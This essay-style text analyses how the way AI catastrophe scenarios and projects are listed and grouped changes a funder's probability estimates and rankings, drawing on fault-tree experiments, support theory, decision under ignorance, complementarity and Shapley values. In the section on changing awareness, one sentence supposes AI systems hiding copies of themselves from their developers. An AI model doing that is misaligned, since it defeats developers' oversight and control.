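In the group whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, "all other problems" gained only 6 of the 39 percentage points that belonged there. The other 33 points went to the branches still listed. A second experiment gave the same result and also found that people who saw a shorter tree thought the car was less likely to fail. A funder who leaves a danger off the list may therefore underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge each danger's share of it.

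The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the tree with three branches missing gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but the answers of those who saw the full tree implied it should get 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with about a sixth for students in the comparable group. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

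Fischhoff and colleagues also tried the opposite change. When they showed one branch as two separate branches, people judged that cause more important.

### Forgetting or equal shares

If people simply forget what they can't see, a longer list should produce better estimates. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that forgetting was a large part of the problem, but that ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to also contributed.

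Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a more general account in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events. A description's *support* is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis is its support divided by the combined support for it and its alternative. Describing an event in more detail, which psychologists call *unpacking*, tends to increase its support. In their experiments, unpacking an event raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it.

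According to the theory, people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but their probabilities for the separate parts of an event add up to more than their probability for the whole. The funder who put misuse at 10%, but biological and cyber attacks at 8% and 5%, showed this pattern. The pattern was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so asking "in how many of 1,000 possible futures?" instead of "how likely?" may help a little.

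Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that forgetting and ambiguity can't fully explain why probability estimates depend on which items are listed. They suggest that people start by giving every item the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their five studies found that estimates were biased towards equal probabilities, both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. If they are right, a longer list can introduce another error, because a danger split into more items starts with a larger share of the probability.

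Questions about the weather support their view. People asked for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week tend to think of two possibilities and drift towards 1/2. If they are asked instead for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven and drift towards 1/7, although they know about all seven days in both cases. In the original experiment, which included other questions of the same type, 49% of people given the second kind of wording answered with exactly the equal share, compared with 19% of those given the first.

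*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated this experiment and three others from the same article with 603 Americans, and found the effect in most of the scenarios. A review of that work, *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), counts one effect as large as the original, seven smaller ones in the same direction, and two indistinguishable from zero. In one of the original studies, people chose between two options with real rewards, and 23% took the riskier one under one wording, compared with 11% under the other. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for that result. The evidence that wording changes stated probabilities is therefore better than the evidence that it changes decisions. But wording can still affect the decisions of a funder who puts stated probabilities into a formula and follows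 the result.

Knowledge of the subject reduces the effect. Fox and Clemen asked Duke MBA students to estimate the probabilities of various salary ranges for recent graduates. The students' estimates for Harvard law graduates depended heavily on how finely the researchers had divided the ranges, but their estimates for graduates of their own programme depended on it much less. Leading experts in decision analysis also showed the bias, so skill with probability was not enough to prevent it.

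*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of how people form judgements, offers an explanation. In a simplified version, people recall some examples and add one imaginary example for each alternative they have in mind. Suppose someone remembers six weeks, and Sunday was the hottest day in one of them. If they have two alternatives in mind, they estimate (1 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 25%. If they have seven, they estimate (1 + 1) / (6 + 7), or about 15%. If they remember 60 weeks, and Sunday was hottest in ten, the estimates are about 18% and 16%, so the list hardly matters. People estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe have no such record, so they are closer to the Duke students thinking about Harvard lawyers.

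### A list that reverses the ranking

Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, give a formula for this kind of judgement. Every event has a weight, and a person who reads a list of events judges each one's probability to be

probability of an event = its weight / sum of the weights of all the events on the list

The choice of list can matter only if the weight of a whole can differ from the combined weight of its parts, as Ahn and Ergin allow. They illustrate the problem with the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses was 2/3. He gave equal weight to three cases: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. The first case covers two of the four equally likely results, so the right answer is 3/4.

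Suppose a funder gives a weight of 5 to a catastrophe from misalignment, 3 to a catastrophe from people using AI to do harm, and 32 to no catastrophe. A colleague then splits the second scenario into misuse and power concentration, and the funder gives each a weight of 2.

| Scenario | Weight on short list | Probability | Weight on long list | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 5 | 12.5% | 5 | 12.2% |
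| Harm by people using AI | 3 | 7.5% | – | – |
| Misuse | – | – | 2 | 4.9% |
| Power concentration | – | – | 2 | 4.9% |
| No catastrophe | 32 | 80.0% | 32 | 78.0% |
| Total | 40 | 100% | 41 | 100% |

Project X would remove 10% of the misalignment risk. Project Y would remove 15% of each part of the risk from people using AI. In this example, every catastrophe is equally bad. On the short list, X removes 1.25 percentage points of risk and Y removes 1.13, so the funder chooses X. On the long list, X removes 1.22 and Y removes 1.46, so the funder chooses Y.

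The marginal value formula works correctly both times, and the probabilities on each list add up to 100%, so a funder who checks only the totals will miss the contradiction between the lists. Harm by people using AI has a probability of 7.5% on one list and 9.8% on the other. By the law of total probability, the two figures must be equal, but the law doesn't determine which one to change.

The example doesn't need an unusually large effect. In it, the probability of harm by people using AI rises by less than a third. When the researchers removed other branches from the tree, the share for battery faults rose by more than 60%.

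The choice of scenarios can change the ranking only if the two projects are close in value. X beats Y as long as harm by people using AI has a total weight below 3.33. If Y removed 30% of that risk instead of 15%, it would win on both lists. The choice of scenarios also doesn't affect the ranking of two projects that reduce the same risk, provided each removes the same fraction of every part. For example, a project that removed 12% of the misalignment risk would beat X on any list.

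Either the shorter or the longer list could mislead. If the funder had been thinking only of terrorists, and the words "power concentration" remind them of coups, the total weight of 4 is probably the better estimate and Y should win. If they already had both in mind, the extra weight comes from adding a line to the list. Ahn and Ergin describe a customer who would pay more for health insurance if the policy mentioned laminotomies, a type of back surgery, although it already covered all surgery. They note that her behaviour would look much the same whether she had never heard of the operation or had known about it and overlooked it. A funder can at least ask people what they had in mind when they gave the first figure.

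### Choosing without any probabilities

Some funders may refuse to give probabilities, because any figure for an unprecedented catastrophe seems invented. Decision theorists call a choice made without probabilities a *decision under ignorance*. One classic method for such decisions is the *Laplace rule*, under which the funder gives every *state of nature* the same probability and picks the option with the highest expected utility. A state of nature is a way the world could be that doesn't depend on the choice.

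The result depends on how the person divides up the states. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example with two options and two states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 8 | 2 | (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 7 | (1 + 7) / 2 = 4 |

Option 1 ranks first. Someone then splits State 2 into two states with the same outcomes as State 2, for instance by specifying whether it is raining.

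| | State 1 | State 2, rain | State 2, no rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | (8 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | (1 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 5 |

Option 2 wins, although nothing relevant has changed. The economist Ken Binmore considers this fatal to the rule. Gustafsson replies that the same objection would rule out every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance, and proves that no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

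- expansion consistency: adding another option doesn't change how two existing options compare;
- pairwise state symmetry: if there are only two options, and swapping the outcomes of two states turns one option into the other, they are equally good, provided neither state is more probable;
- state-individuation invariance: splitting a state into two duplicates doesn't change how options compare;
- strong statewise dominance: an option that is at least as good in every state, and better in some state, is better;
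- transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The proof uses three options. State T has two duplicate parts, T₁ and T₂.

| | S | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. Before anyone splits T, A gives 2 in S and 1 in T, while B gives 1 in S and 2 in T. Each is the other with the outcomes swapped, so by symmetry they are equally good.
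2. Split T into T₁ and T₂. By state-individuation invariance, A and B are still equally good.
3. Add C. By expansion consistency, A and B are still equally good.
4. Now take B and C alone. Swapping the outcomes in S and T₂ turns one into the other, so by symmetry they are equally good. By expansion consistency, this remains true when A is also available.
5. A equals B and B equals C, so by transitivity A equals C.
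6. But C is as good as A in S and T₂ and better in T₁, so by dominance C is better than A. This contradicts step 5.

The best-known alternatives to the Laplace rule each violate at least one condition. *Maximin* ranks options by their worst outcome. A and C both have a worst outcome of 1, so maximin ranks them equally, which violates strong dominance.

*Minimax regret* ranks options by their largest *regret*, which is how far an option falls short of the best available one in a given state. A and C both have a largest regret of 1, so this rule violates strong dominance too. It also violates expansion consistency. In Gustafsson's first table, Option 1 has a largest regret of 5 and Option 2 has one of 7, so Option 1 ranks higher. Adding an option that gives 0 in State 1 and 12 in State 2 raises Option 1's largest regret to 10 and leaves Option 2's at 7, so Option 2 now ranks higher.

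*Leximin* ranks options by their worst outcomes, breaking ties by the next worst, and so on. It respects strong dominance but violates state-individuation invariance. Before the split, A and B tie because each has one outcome of 1 and one of 2. Afterwards, A has outcomes of 1, 1 and 2, while B has 1, 2 and 2, so B ranks higher because its second-worst outcome is better.

Someone might object that pairwise state symmetry assumes equal probabilities, so the proof works only against people who accept the Laplace rule. Gustafsson answers that maximin and minimax regret also satisfy the condition.

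The theorem doesn't apply to a ranking built on definite probabilities. Suppose S and T each have a probability of 1/2. Splitting T divides its probability between the two parts, for example 1/4 each. Step 4 then fails, because S is more probable than T₂ and symmetry no longer applies. A and B both have an expected utility of 1.5, C has 1.75, and there is no contradiction. A funder willing to assign probabilities can therefore satisfy dominance, transitivity and expansion consistency without letting duplicate states affect the choice.

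However, the probabilities must be based on something other than the number of scenarios listed. A funder who assigns 25% to each of four scenarios because they have no idea which is likelier is using the Laplace rule, and will change each figure to 20% if a colleague adds a fifth scenario.

Gustafsson considers whether there could be one correct way to divide the states. Two states might count as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. This would avoid arbitrary splits, but it would probably greatly increase the number of states, since for almost any distinction someone could think of an option that depends on it. For example, an attack on a Tuesday and an attack on a Wednesday would be separate states, because one possible option is to hire a guard who works only on Tuesdays.

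### Scenarios nobody has thought of

The marginal value formula requires a list of scenarios that covers every possibility, but no funder can name them all. The usual solution is to add a *catch-all* scenario, such as "some other catastrophe". This completes the list and lets the funder count the benefits of general-purpose projects, like emergency planning, that could help in a disaster nobody has described.

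The catch-all doesn't give the funder any evidence about those benefits. Suppose the short list above includes a 4% chance of some other catastrophe, with the chance of "no catastrophe" reduced to match. If Project Y would also prevent 5% of these unknown catastrophes, its value rises by 0.2 percentage points to 1.33 and it overtakes X. If it would prevent only 2%, its value is about 1.21 and X stays ahead. Probably no one could tell 2% from 5% without knowing what the catastrophes are. The funder also has to guess their average harm. And the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will make the catch-all too small, even when warned.

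Economists have modelled how a rational person should change their probabilities on becoming aware of something new. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) uses the example of a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's awareness is not exhaustive if they never think of a tsunami, and not fine-grained if they think of one but don't distinguish between a tsunami from the east and one from the west. In Dietrich's model, as in an earlier one by Karni and Vierø, the person keeps the same ratios between the probabilities of events that the discovery doesn't affect.

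For example, suppose a funder with probabilities of 12.5%, 7.5% and 80% discovers a new danger and gives it a probability of 4%. The old scenarios now share 96%, so they fall to 12%, 7.2% and 76.8%. Project X is worth 1.2 points instead of 1.25, and Y is worth 1.08 instead of 1.13. Both values shrink by the same proportion, so their order can't change. Under this rule, a new danger reorders old projects only if some of them also affect it.

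The rule doesn't determine how probable the new danger is, so a funder still has to estimate the 4% by judgement. It also applies only to events that the discovery doesn't affect, and many discoveries will be evidence about old dangers too. If researchers found that AI systems could hide copies of themselves from their developers, a funder should probably raise the probability of misalignment relative to misuse.

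A funder whose list already includes a catch-all, such as "some other catastrophe", can often add a newly discovered danger by taking its probability from the catch-all. If the catch-all has a 5% probability and the new danger accounts for 4 points of that, the catch-all falls to 1% and the other scenarios keep their probabilities. This works only if the catch-all's probability was large enough to cover the new danger.

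In Ahn and Ergin's model, too, events that remain on the list keep the same probabilities relative to each other when someone adds a line. In the earlier example, misalignment and no catastrophe had weights of 5 and 32 on both lists. The same arithmetic can describe a person who has learned of a new danger and a person who has only read a longer list. To tell these cases apart, the funder has to check whether an old line already included the new one. If it did, the new line's probability should be subtracted from the old line's.

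### Correcting for the list

A funder can test whether the ranking depends on the listed scenarios by asking for probabilities under several lists. It is better to give each list to a separate group because, as Ahn and Ergin point out, people can't be made to forget a possibility they have read about. Suppose splitting misalignment into sudden and gradual loss of control gives each part a weight of 3, compared with 5 for the whole. There are then four lists to compare.

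| List | Points removed by X | Points removed by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither risk split | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Harm by people using AI split | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Misalignment split | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Both risks split | 1.43 | 1.43 |

If a funder averages across lists, the ranking still depends on which lists are included. Averaging the first two rows puts Y ahead, by 1.29 to 1.23, but including the third row puts X ahead, by 1.31 to 1.23. Dividing every risk equally finely would require a measure of fineness, and there is no agreed one for risks as different as a coup and a pandemic.

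The range is more informative than the average. X is worth between 1.22 and 1.46 points and Y between 1.10 and 1.46, so these judgements don't give the funder a good reason to prefer either. A project worth 2 points or more on every list would clearly beat both.

Another approach is to keep splitting scenarios until the ranking stops changing. This would have worked for d'Alembert, because two coin tosses have four equally likely results, and splitting those further adds nothing relevant. AI risks have no natural stopping point. Tversky and Koehler called the principle that descriptions shouldn't affect probabilities "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable", because people can't think of every relevant possibility.

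A ranking can also be stable but wrong. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgement as a blend of the evidence for an event and a prior belief that everything on the list is equally likely. Suppose the evidence has a weight of 0.8 and the prior 0.2, and the evidence alone supports the short list's probabilities of 12.5%, 7.5% and 80%. If harm by people using AI takes up one line of three, its judged probability is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 33.3 = 12.7%. If it takes up ten lines of 12, its judged probability is 22.7%, and this approaches 26% as the harm is split into more lines. Y ranks above X on all of these lists and its lead grows with each split, even though the evidence favours X.

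If judgements really do follow such a blend, subtraction can remove the error. The funder asks only yes-or-no questions, so that the equal share is always 50%:

- a catastrophe from either misalignment or people using AI: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26%;
- a catastrophe from misalignment: 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 20%;
- a catastrophe from people using AI: 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 16%.

Taking 20 from 26 leaves 6 points for people using AI, and taking 16 from 26 leaves 10 points for misalignment. Both are four fifths of what the evidence supports, so their ratio is correct. X is now correctly ranked above Y, at 1.0 to 0.9. The method fails if the pull towards equal shares is stronger for some questions than for others, which may well happen when people know more about one danger than another.

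Fox and Clemen's results suggest a simpler remedy: asking people about things they know well. A biosecurity specialist may have no better idea than anyone else of the chance of an engineered pandemic, but may know what fraction of DNA orders companies already screen and how easily a buyer could avoid screening. Such estimates should depend less on which scenarios are listed. They can narrow the uncertainty about how much of a risk a project removes, though the funder still needs a probability for the risk itself.

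## Does it matter how interventions are grouped and how catastrophes are weighed?

Marginal value is independent of how risks are categorized only when the list of projects is fixed. Someone has to decide what counts as one project, and that decision is also a kind of categorization, applied to interventions instead of risks.

Suppose a funder has $20m and can choose among three projects that cost $10m each. The first is a tool that lets inspectors search the inside of an AI model for hidden loyalties. The second is a campaign for a law that requires AI companies to let inspectors in. The third is unrelated, such as a stockpile of protective masks. The numbers are invented.

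| What the funder pays for | Basis points removed |
|---|---|
| Audit tool alone | 0 |
| Audit law alone | 2 |
| Rival alone | 12 |
| Rival and tool | 12 |
| Rival and law | 14 |
| Tool and law | 30 |

Without the law, the tool achieves nothing because no company has to let anyone use it. Inspectors would achieve little with the law alone, since they would miss most hidden loyalties using existing methods.

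If the funder ranks the projects individually, the rival comes first with 12 basis points, the law second with 2 and the tool last. The funder pays for the rival and the law and removes 14 basis points. If the list instead combines the tool and the law into a single $20m project, that project ranks first because it removes 15 basis points per $10m. The funder then pays for the tool and the law and removes 30 basis points.

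Rescoring the projects after each grant doesn't help. Once the funder has bought the rival, the law still adds only 2. The tool would add 28 after the law, but by then the funder has no money left. The result would be better if the rival were worse. If the rival removed only 1 basis point, the funder would buy the law first and then the tool, which would now add 28, for a total of 30.

Evaluating projects in larger groups isn't always better. Suppose a funder has $20m, and an organisation requests all of it for two unrelated $10m projects, one that would reduce risk by 20 basis points and one that would reduce it by 4. Another applicant offers a reduction of 10 basis points for $10m. The package wins because it averages 12 basis points per $10m, and the funder gets a total reduction of 24. Ranking the three projects separately would fund the best two, for a total of 30. An applicant can therefore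 get money for a weak project by bundling it with a strong one.

### When ranking one project at a time works

Health economists rank treatments in *league tables*. *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* describes the usual rule, which is to start with the treatment that costs least per unit of health gained and move down the table until the budget runs out. The rule assumes that a health service can buy at least somewhat more or less of each treatment. *Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa* notes that it also assumes treatments work independently of each other.

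If projects are independent and divisible, and each has constant or diminishing returns, a funder achieves the most total value by putting each successive $10m where it adds the most. Under these conditions, funding one project doesn't change the value of another, and no project needs a less valuable first step before a more valuable second one.

The rule can fail if projects are indivisible. Suppose the funder has $20m, one project costs $12m and removes 18 basis points of risk, and two others cost $10m each and remove 14 each. The first project removes the most per dollar, but after funding it, the remaining $8m is too little for either of the others. The funder removes 18 basis points instead of the 28 it would have removed by funding the other two. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* discusses this "lumpiness" in hospitals, where it comes from fixed costs and equipment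 such as MRI machines, and suggests dividing patients into subgroups with roughly constant returns. That works for joint replacements, because a hospital can operate first on the patients who would benefit most, but a funder can't divide a project like passing a law in the same way.

Overlapping projects cause a milder problem. Suppose two specialised security projects each remove 10 basis points of risk, and a general one removes 12, of which 6 duplicate the first specialised project and 6 the second. A funder who can afford two projects and chooses by marginal value picks the general one first, then gains only 4 from either of the others, for a total of 16, whereas the two specialised projects would have removed 20.

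Mathematicians have worked out how large such losses can be. Bai and Bilmes (2018) explain in *Greed is Still Good* that a set of options is *submodular* if the value each option adds never increases as others are chosen. This is true of overlapping projects. If the funder can choose a fixed number of projects, picking the best next one each time achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible total.

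Projects that reinforce each other, which economists call *complements*, have no such guarantee in general. Bai and Bilmes derive one for lists on which projects may reinforce each other but never overlap. It depends on the ratio of what a project achieves alone to what it adds when the funder has bought everything else. If this ratio is at least one half for every project, picking one at a time achieves at least half of the best total. The audit tool achieves 0 alone and adds 28 to the others, so its ratio is zero and this result guarantees nothing for a list that includes it.

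### Comparing whole sets

A funder can avoid deciding how to group projects by scoring every set of projects it can afford. It then scores the set containing both the tool and the law, whether they are listed together or separately. The funder has to start from the smallest pieces that can be funded separately, because it can't leave out the weak half of a package that is listed as one project.

The difficulty is the number of sets. Each project is either in a set or out of it, so 20 projects make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets. If each project costs $10m and the funder has $60m, the funder can still choose six of them in 38,760 ways. In the worst case every set needs its own estimate, and *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (Feldman and Izsak, 2014) explains that, in general, no fast method can get acceptably close to the best set.

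They offer a compromise in which the funder lists, for each project, the other projects that could make it more valuable. At each step, the funder scores every project together with any combination of its listed partners, and buys the best group. If no project has more than *d* partners and the funder can choose a fixed number of projects, a version of this method achieves at least 1 − e^(−1/(*d* + 1)) of the best total. That is 63% with no partners, 39% with one and 28% with two. These are worst-case guarantees. In the example, the method finds the tool and the law at once.

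*Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018) uses a similar method that compares all groups up to a certain size at each step. Twenty projects make only 210 groups of one or two, so a funder could give each group a rough score. It may be enough to ask each applicant which other project, if funded, would make theirs much more valuable.

### Benefits that arrive all at once

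Complementarity can also arise within a project, when the first grants achieve little until later ones arrive. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that this undermines the usual way of evaluating charities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. They say the movement's evaluators practise "myopic marginalism", which means dividing a programme's past benefits by its past costs, or the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs, and assuming that the next dollar will do about as well.

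That assumption is reasonable for mosquito nets, because one more net does about as much good as the last one. It fails for a farmer who needs to move a rock that only two people can lift. The first worker can't move the rock alone, so a farmer who judges each hire separately concludes that workers are useless and never hires the second.

Côté and Steuwer think campaigns against oppressive customs are like this. Families in China bound their daughters' feet partly because other families did, and a daughter with unbound feet would have struggled to marry. Persuading the first few families to stop did them little good. But once a large enough minority had stopped, the thousand-year-old custom ended within a generation. An evaluator who looked at returns before that point would have advised against funding the campaign.

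A funder can handle a known threshold by comparing whole packages of grants, as with the laboratory that achieved nothing until it had $30m. But nobody knows in advance how much persuasion will be enough for a custom or a law.

Côté and Steuwer reject the view that donors should prefer charities with proven effects, because a method that can't detect a type of benefit gives no evidence that the benefit is small. They accept that a donor may choose the proven charity out of a dislike of uncertainty, but deny that rationality requires this. They conclude that evaluators can't fully rank the two kinds of charity and that donors may choose either. They seem right about the limits of past returns, but a funder can also estimate the chance of success directly.

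### Does uncertainty smooth out a threshold?

Suppose a campaign would remove 100 basis points of risk if it succeeded, but the funder doesn't know whether success requires a total of $10m, $20m, $30m, $40m or $50m. If the funder thinks these five totals are equally likely, each $10m raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and removes 20 basis points of risk in expectation. The actual benefit still comes all at once, but the expected benefit rises steadily with funding, so the funder can rank the campaign in the ordinary way.

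The philosopher Shelly Kagan applied this reasoning to factory farming. Buying one chicken probably doesn't change how many chickens farmers raise. But if every *T*th purchase triggers an order for another *T* chickens, a shopper who doesn't know where the threshold lies has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* more chickens to suffer, which is one more chicken in expectation.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defends most of this argument against the philosopher Mark Budolfson, who imagines a man selling paper T-shirts. The man prints 20,000 a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One more sale has almost no chance of being the 18,001st, so its expected effect on production is close to zero. Hedden replies that this depends on knowing both the threshold and how many others will buy, so Kagan's argument still applies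 to a shopper who knows neither.

Funders may know more than shoppers. For example, a lobbyist can count the votes for a bill, which makes the returns lumpy again. Suppose the funder thinks $30m is the most likely total for the campaign, and compares the campaign with a rival that removes 15 basis points of risk for every $10m.

| Total the campaign needs | Probability | Expected basis points from that $10m |
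|---|---|---|
| $10m | 10% | 10 |
| $20m | 20% | 20 |
| $30m | 40% | 40 |
| $40m | 20% | 20 |
| $50m | 10% | 10 |

A funder choosing $10m at a time never starts the campaign, because its first $10m is worth 10 basis points and the rival's is worth 15. But $30m spent on the campaign removes 70 basis points in expectation, compared with 45 for the rival. Uncertainty therefore makes the ordinary ranking reliable only if later money is no more likely than earlier money to be what makes the campaign succeed.

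Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, thinks this condition is often plausible, such as for a political campaign that already has plenty of money, but warns that evaluators who assume diminishing returns everywhere could miss the exceptions. Such evaluators tell donors to take the easiest gains first, when it might be better to save up for a larger project or to pool money. In Broi's example, two donors achieve 2 units of good if both back the large project, 1 if both back the easy one, and 0.6 if each backs a different one. A donor who expects the other to back the easy project does best by backing it too, so both may end up achieving 1 unit instead of 2.

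Early grants can also affect how much later work costs. If a funder pays for voluntary audits because they are cheap, companies may cite the audits as proof that a law is unnecessary, which would make it more expensive to campaign for one.

### Dividing the credit

Côté and Steuwer say that in principle the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, solves the farmer's problem. A participant's Shapley value is the amount they add when they arrive, averaged over every possible order of arrival. Each of the two workers adds nothing when arriving first and moves one rock when arriving second, so each has a Shapley value of half a rock.

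For the tool and the law there are two orders:

- tool first: the tool adds 0 and the law adds 30;
- law first: the law adds 2 and the tool adds 28.

The averages are 14 for the tool and 16 for the law. The rival works independently, so its value is 12 in any order. A funder who ranks by Shapley value therefore buys the law and the tool, which is the best choice.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends the formula to donors because it prevents double counting. If Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, they can jointly fund a project worth 15 or separately fund projects worth 10 each. Each can truthfully claim that the joint project's full value of 15 depended on their money, so each prefers it to a separate project worth 10, even though the two separate projects would produce 20 in total. The Shapley value credits each donor with only 7.5 for the joint project, so both choose the separate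 ones.

However, Shapley credit poorly predicts what the next grant will achieve. If the funder has only $10m, the Shapley ranking still puts the law first, with a value of 16, even though funding the law would reduce risk by only 2 basis points and funding its rival would reduce it by 12.

The Shapley value also depends on how the funder groups the participants. Suppose the funder lists the $10m campaign for the law as two $5m projects, drafting the bill and lobbying for it, each useless without the other. The tool now adds 28 only when it comes last of the three, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value falls to 9.3. Drafting and lobbying get 10.3 each and cost half as much. The funder buys both, then prefers the rival at 12 to the tool at 9.3, and again removes 14 basis points.

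Sempere found the same dependence in an invented case. An Indian state spends $60m to vaccinate 30% of its ten million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's cost is $0.40 per vaccination. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's cost is $2.20. That is still less than the government's cost of about $17, and Sempere suggests that this ranking is robust. But by the same arithmetic, the charity is no longer cheaper if the government consists of 85 necessary agencies.

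Even with an agreed list of participants, someone calculating the Shapley value has to estimate what every possible combination of them would achieve. Côté and Steuwer think this rules out the Shapley value for social customs, because one would need to know where the threshold is. A funder who had all those estimates could pick the best affordable combination without dividing the credit.

### Is a cause just a large intervention?

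If a unit can be one project or a pair, a whole cause might seem to be just a very large unit, and some effective altruists have argued that it is. Animal welfare, for example, can be one cause or two, farmed animals and wild animals. Someone could divide wild animals into vertebrates and invertebrates, and keep dividing until the pieces are what most people would call interventions. On this view, choosing a cause is not fundamentally different from choosing a project.

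Defenders of the distinction concede that it would no longer hold if every "cause" were as narrow as mosquito nets in Uganda. But they point out that dividing a cause into narrower ones doesn't widen the comparison. A researcher who compares plant-based meat with campaigns against battery cages still hasn't compared either with nuclear security. Critics answer that almost any two causes fall under some larger heading. Helping people alive today and helping people in the distant future both fall under "human welfare", yet choosing between them looks like choosing a cause.

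Both sides have a point because they are discussing different decisions. A funder has to choose how large the units are and how widely to compare them. A category budget limits the comparison to projects within the category, even if the category is divided into 50 small projects. Ranking by marginal value removes that limit but still needs units. A sensible unit is something the funder can buy, whose value doesn't depend much on the funder's other purchases. By this test, the tool and the law belong together in one unit, and "misuse" is too broad to be a unit because a funder can't buy a reduction in misuse directly.

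### Weighing different catastrophes

A ranking across all risks also needs a common measure of harm. The running example gave every catastrophe a harm of 1. A funder might instead think lasting tyranny is half as bad as the other catastrophes, perhaps because people would survive it and might one day overthrow it. This funder would accept two more basis points of tyranny risk to remove one basis point of risk from another catastrophe.

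To apply the weight, the funder multiplies the power-concentration column by one half. Security scores 7 + 8 + 3.5 = 18.5, and audits score 8 + 0 + 6 = 14. The table shows the results for this weight and three others.

| Harm of lasting tyranny (others = 1) | Security | Audits | Screening | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 14 | 16 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 15 |
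| 2 | 29 | 32 | 16 | 12 |

Audits rank second when tyranny has a weight of 1, but last when the weight is 0.5. The drop happens at two thirds, where audits, screening and alignment research all score 16. Above 1.4, audits overtake security and rank first. A disagreement about how bad tyranny is can therefore affect the ranking of audits more than a fairly large error in estimating what they achieve.

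As with the earlier change in the harm of misuse, the result here depends on values, not on labels. If the funder splits power concentration into coups by governments and coups by companies and gives both a weight of 0.5, audits still score 14. Uncertainty about the weight does not matter when comparing projects that affect only tyranny, since a different weight would change their scores by the same proportion.

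But a funder's definition of "catastrophe" can set the weight without anyone noticing. Suppose two funders agree on every probability and both report "basis points of catastrophe removed". One defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths, which gives a bloodless seizure of power a weight of 0. The other uses a definition like Chin's, which includes severe disruption of the global political order, and gives everything that meets it a weight of 1. With $60m and constant returns, the first funder buys alignment research and screening, and the second buys security and audits. They have no project in common, although they may never have deliberately decided how bad tyranny is.

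Côté and Steuwer give a reason to be wary of measures that count only deaths or illness. They argue that oppression is a crime against its victims, who lose their liberty as well as their health, and that ending it is worth more than the resulting gains in health and income. A funder can accept this and still not know whether to give tyranny a weight of 0.5 or 2, and some moral theories may share no scale for settling the question.

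## What do separate budgets for different worldviews protect against?

A funder may not know whether lasting tyranny is half as bad as other catastrophes or twice as bad. It could choose one weight and use it to rank every project, or it could give each view its own budget. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why a large foundation might choose separate budgets. Karnofsky had co-founded the Open Philanthropy Project, whose grants covered causes as different as farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and pandemic preparedness.

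Karnofsky uses *worldview* to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It can combine beliefs about facts, morality and how to reason when evidence is limited. *Worldview diversification* means putting significant resources behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible. A funder can do this through *worldview budgets*, each of which reserves money for the projects that rank highest on one worldview.

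### A worldview is not a risk category

A worldview budget protects the work that looks best under one set of beliefs, rather than work on one type of danger, as a category budget does. Misalignment and misuse could each kill billions of people, so both can matter greatly under the same worldview. Separate budgets for them therefore don't protect a funder whose values are mistaken.

Take two worldviews that differ only about tyranny. On the *survival view*, only catastrophes that kill people count, so lasting tyranny has a harm of 0. On the *liberty view*, lasting tyranny is twice as bad as any other catastrophe. Those two weights gave the four projects these scores earlier, in harm-weighted basis points removed per $10m:

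| Project | Survival view | Liberty view |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 15 | 29 |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | 8 | 32 |
| DNA-synthesis screening | 16 | 16 |
| Alignment research | 18 | 12 |

A funder with $60m who finds the two views equally plausible could reserve $30m for each. The survival budget would go to alignment research and the liberty budget to audits. Either budget could have paid for work on any of the three risks.

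### Karnofsky's reasons

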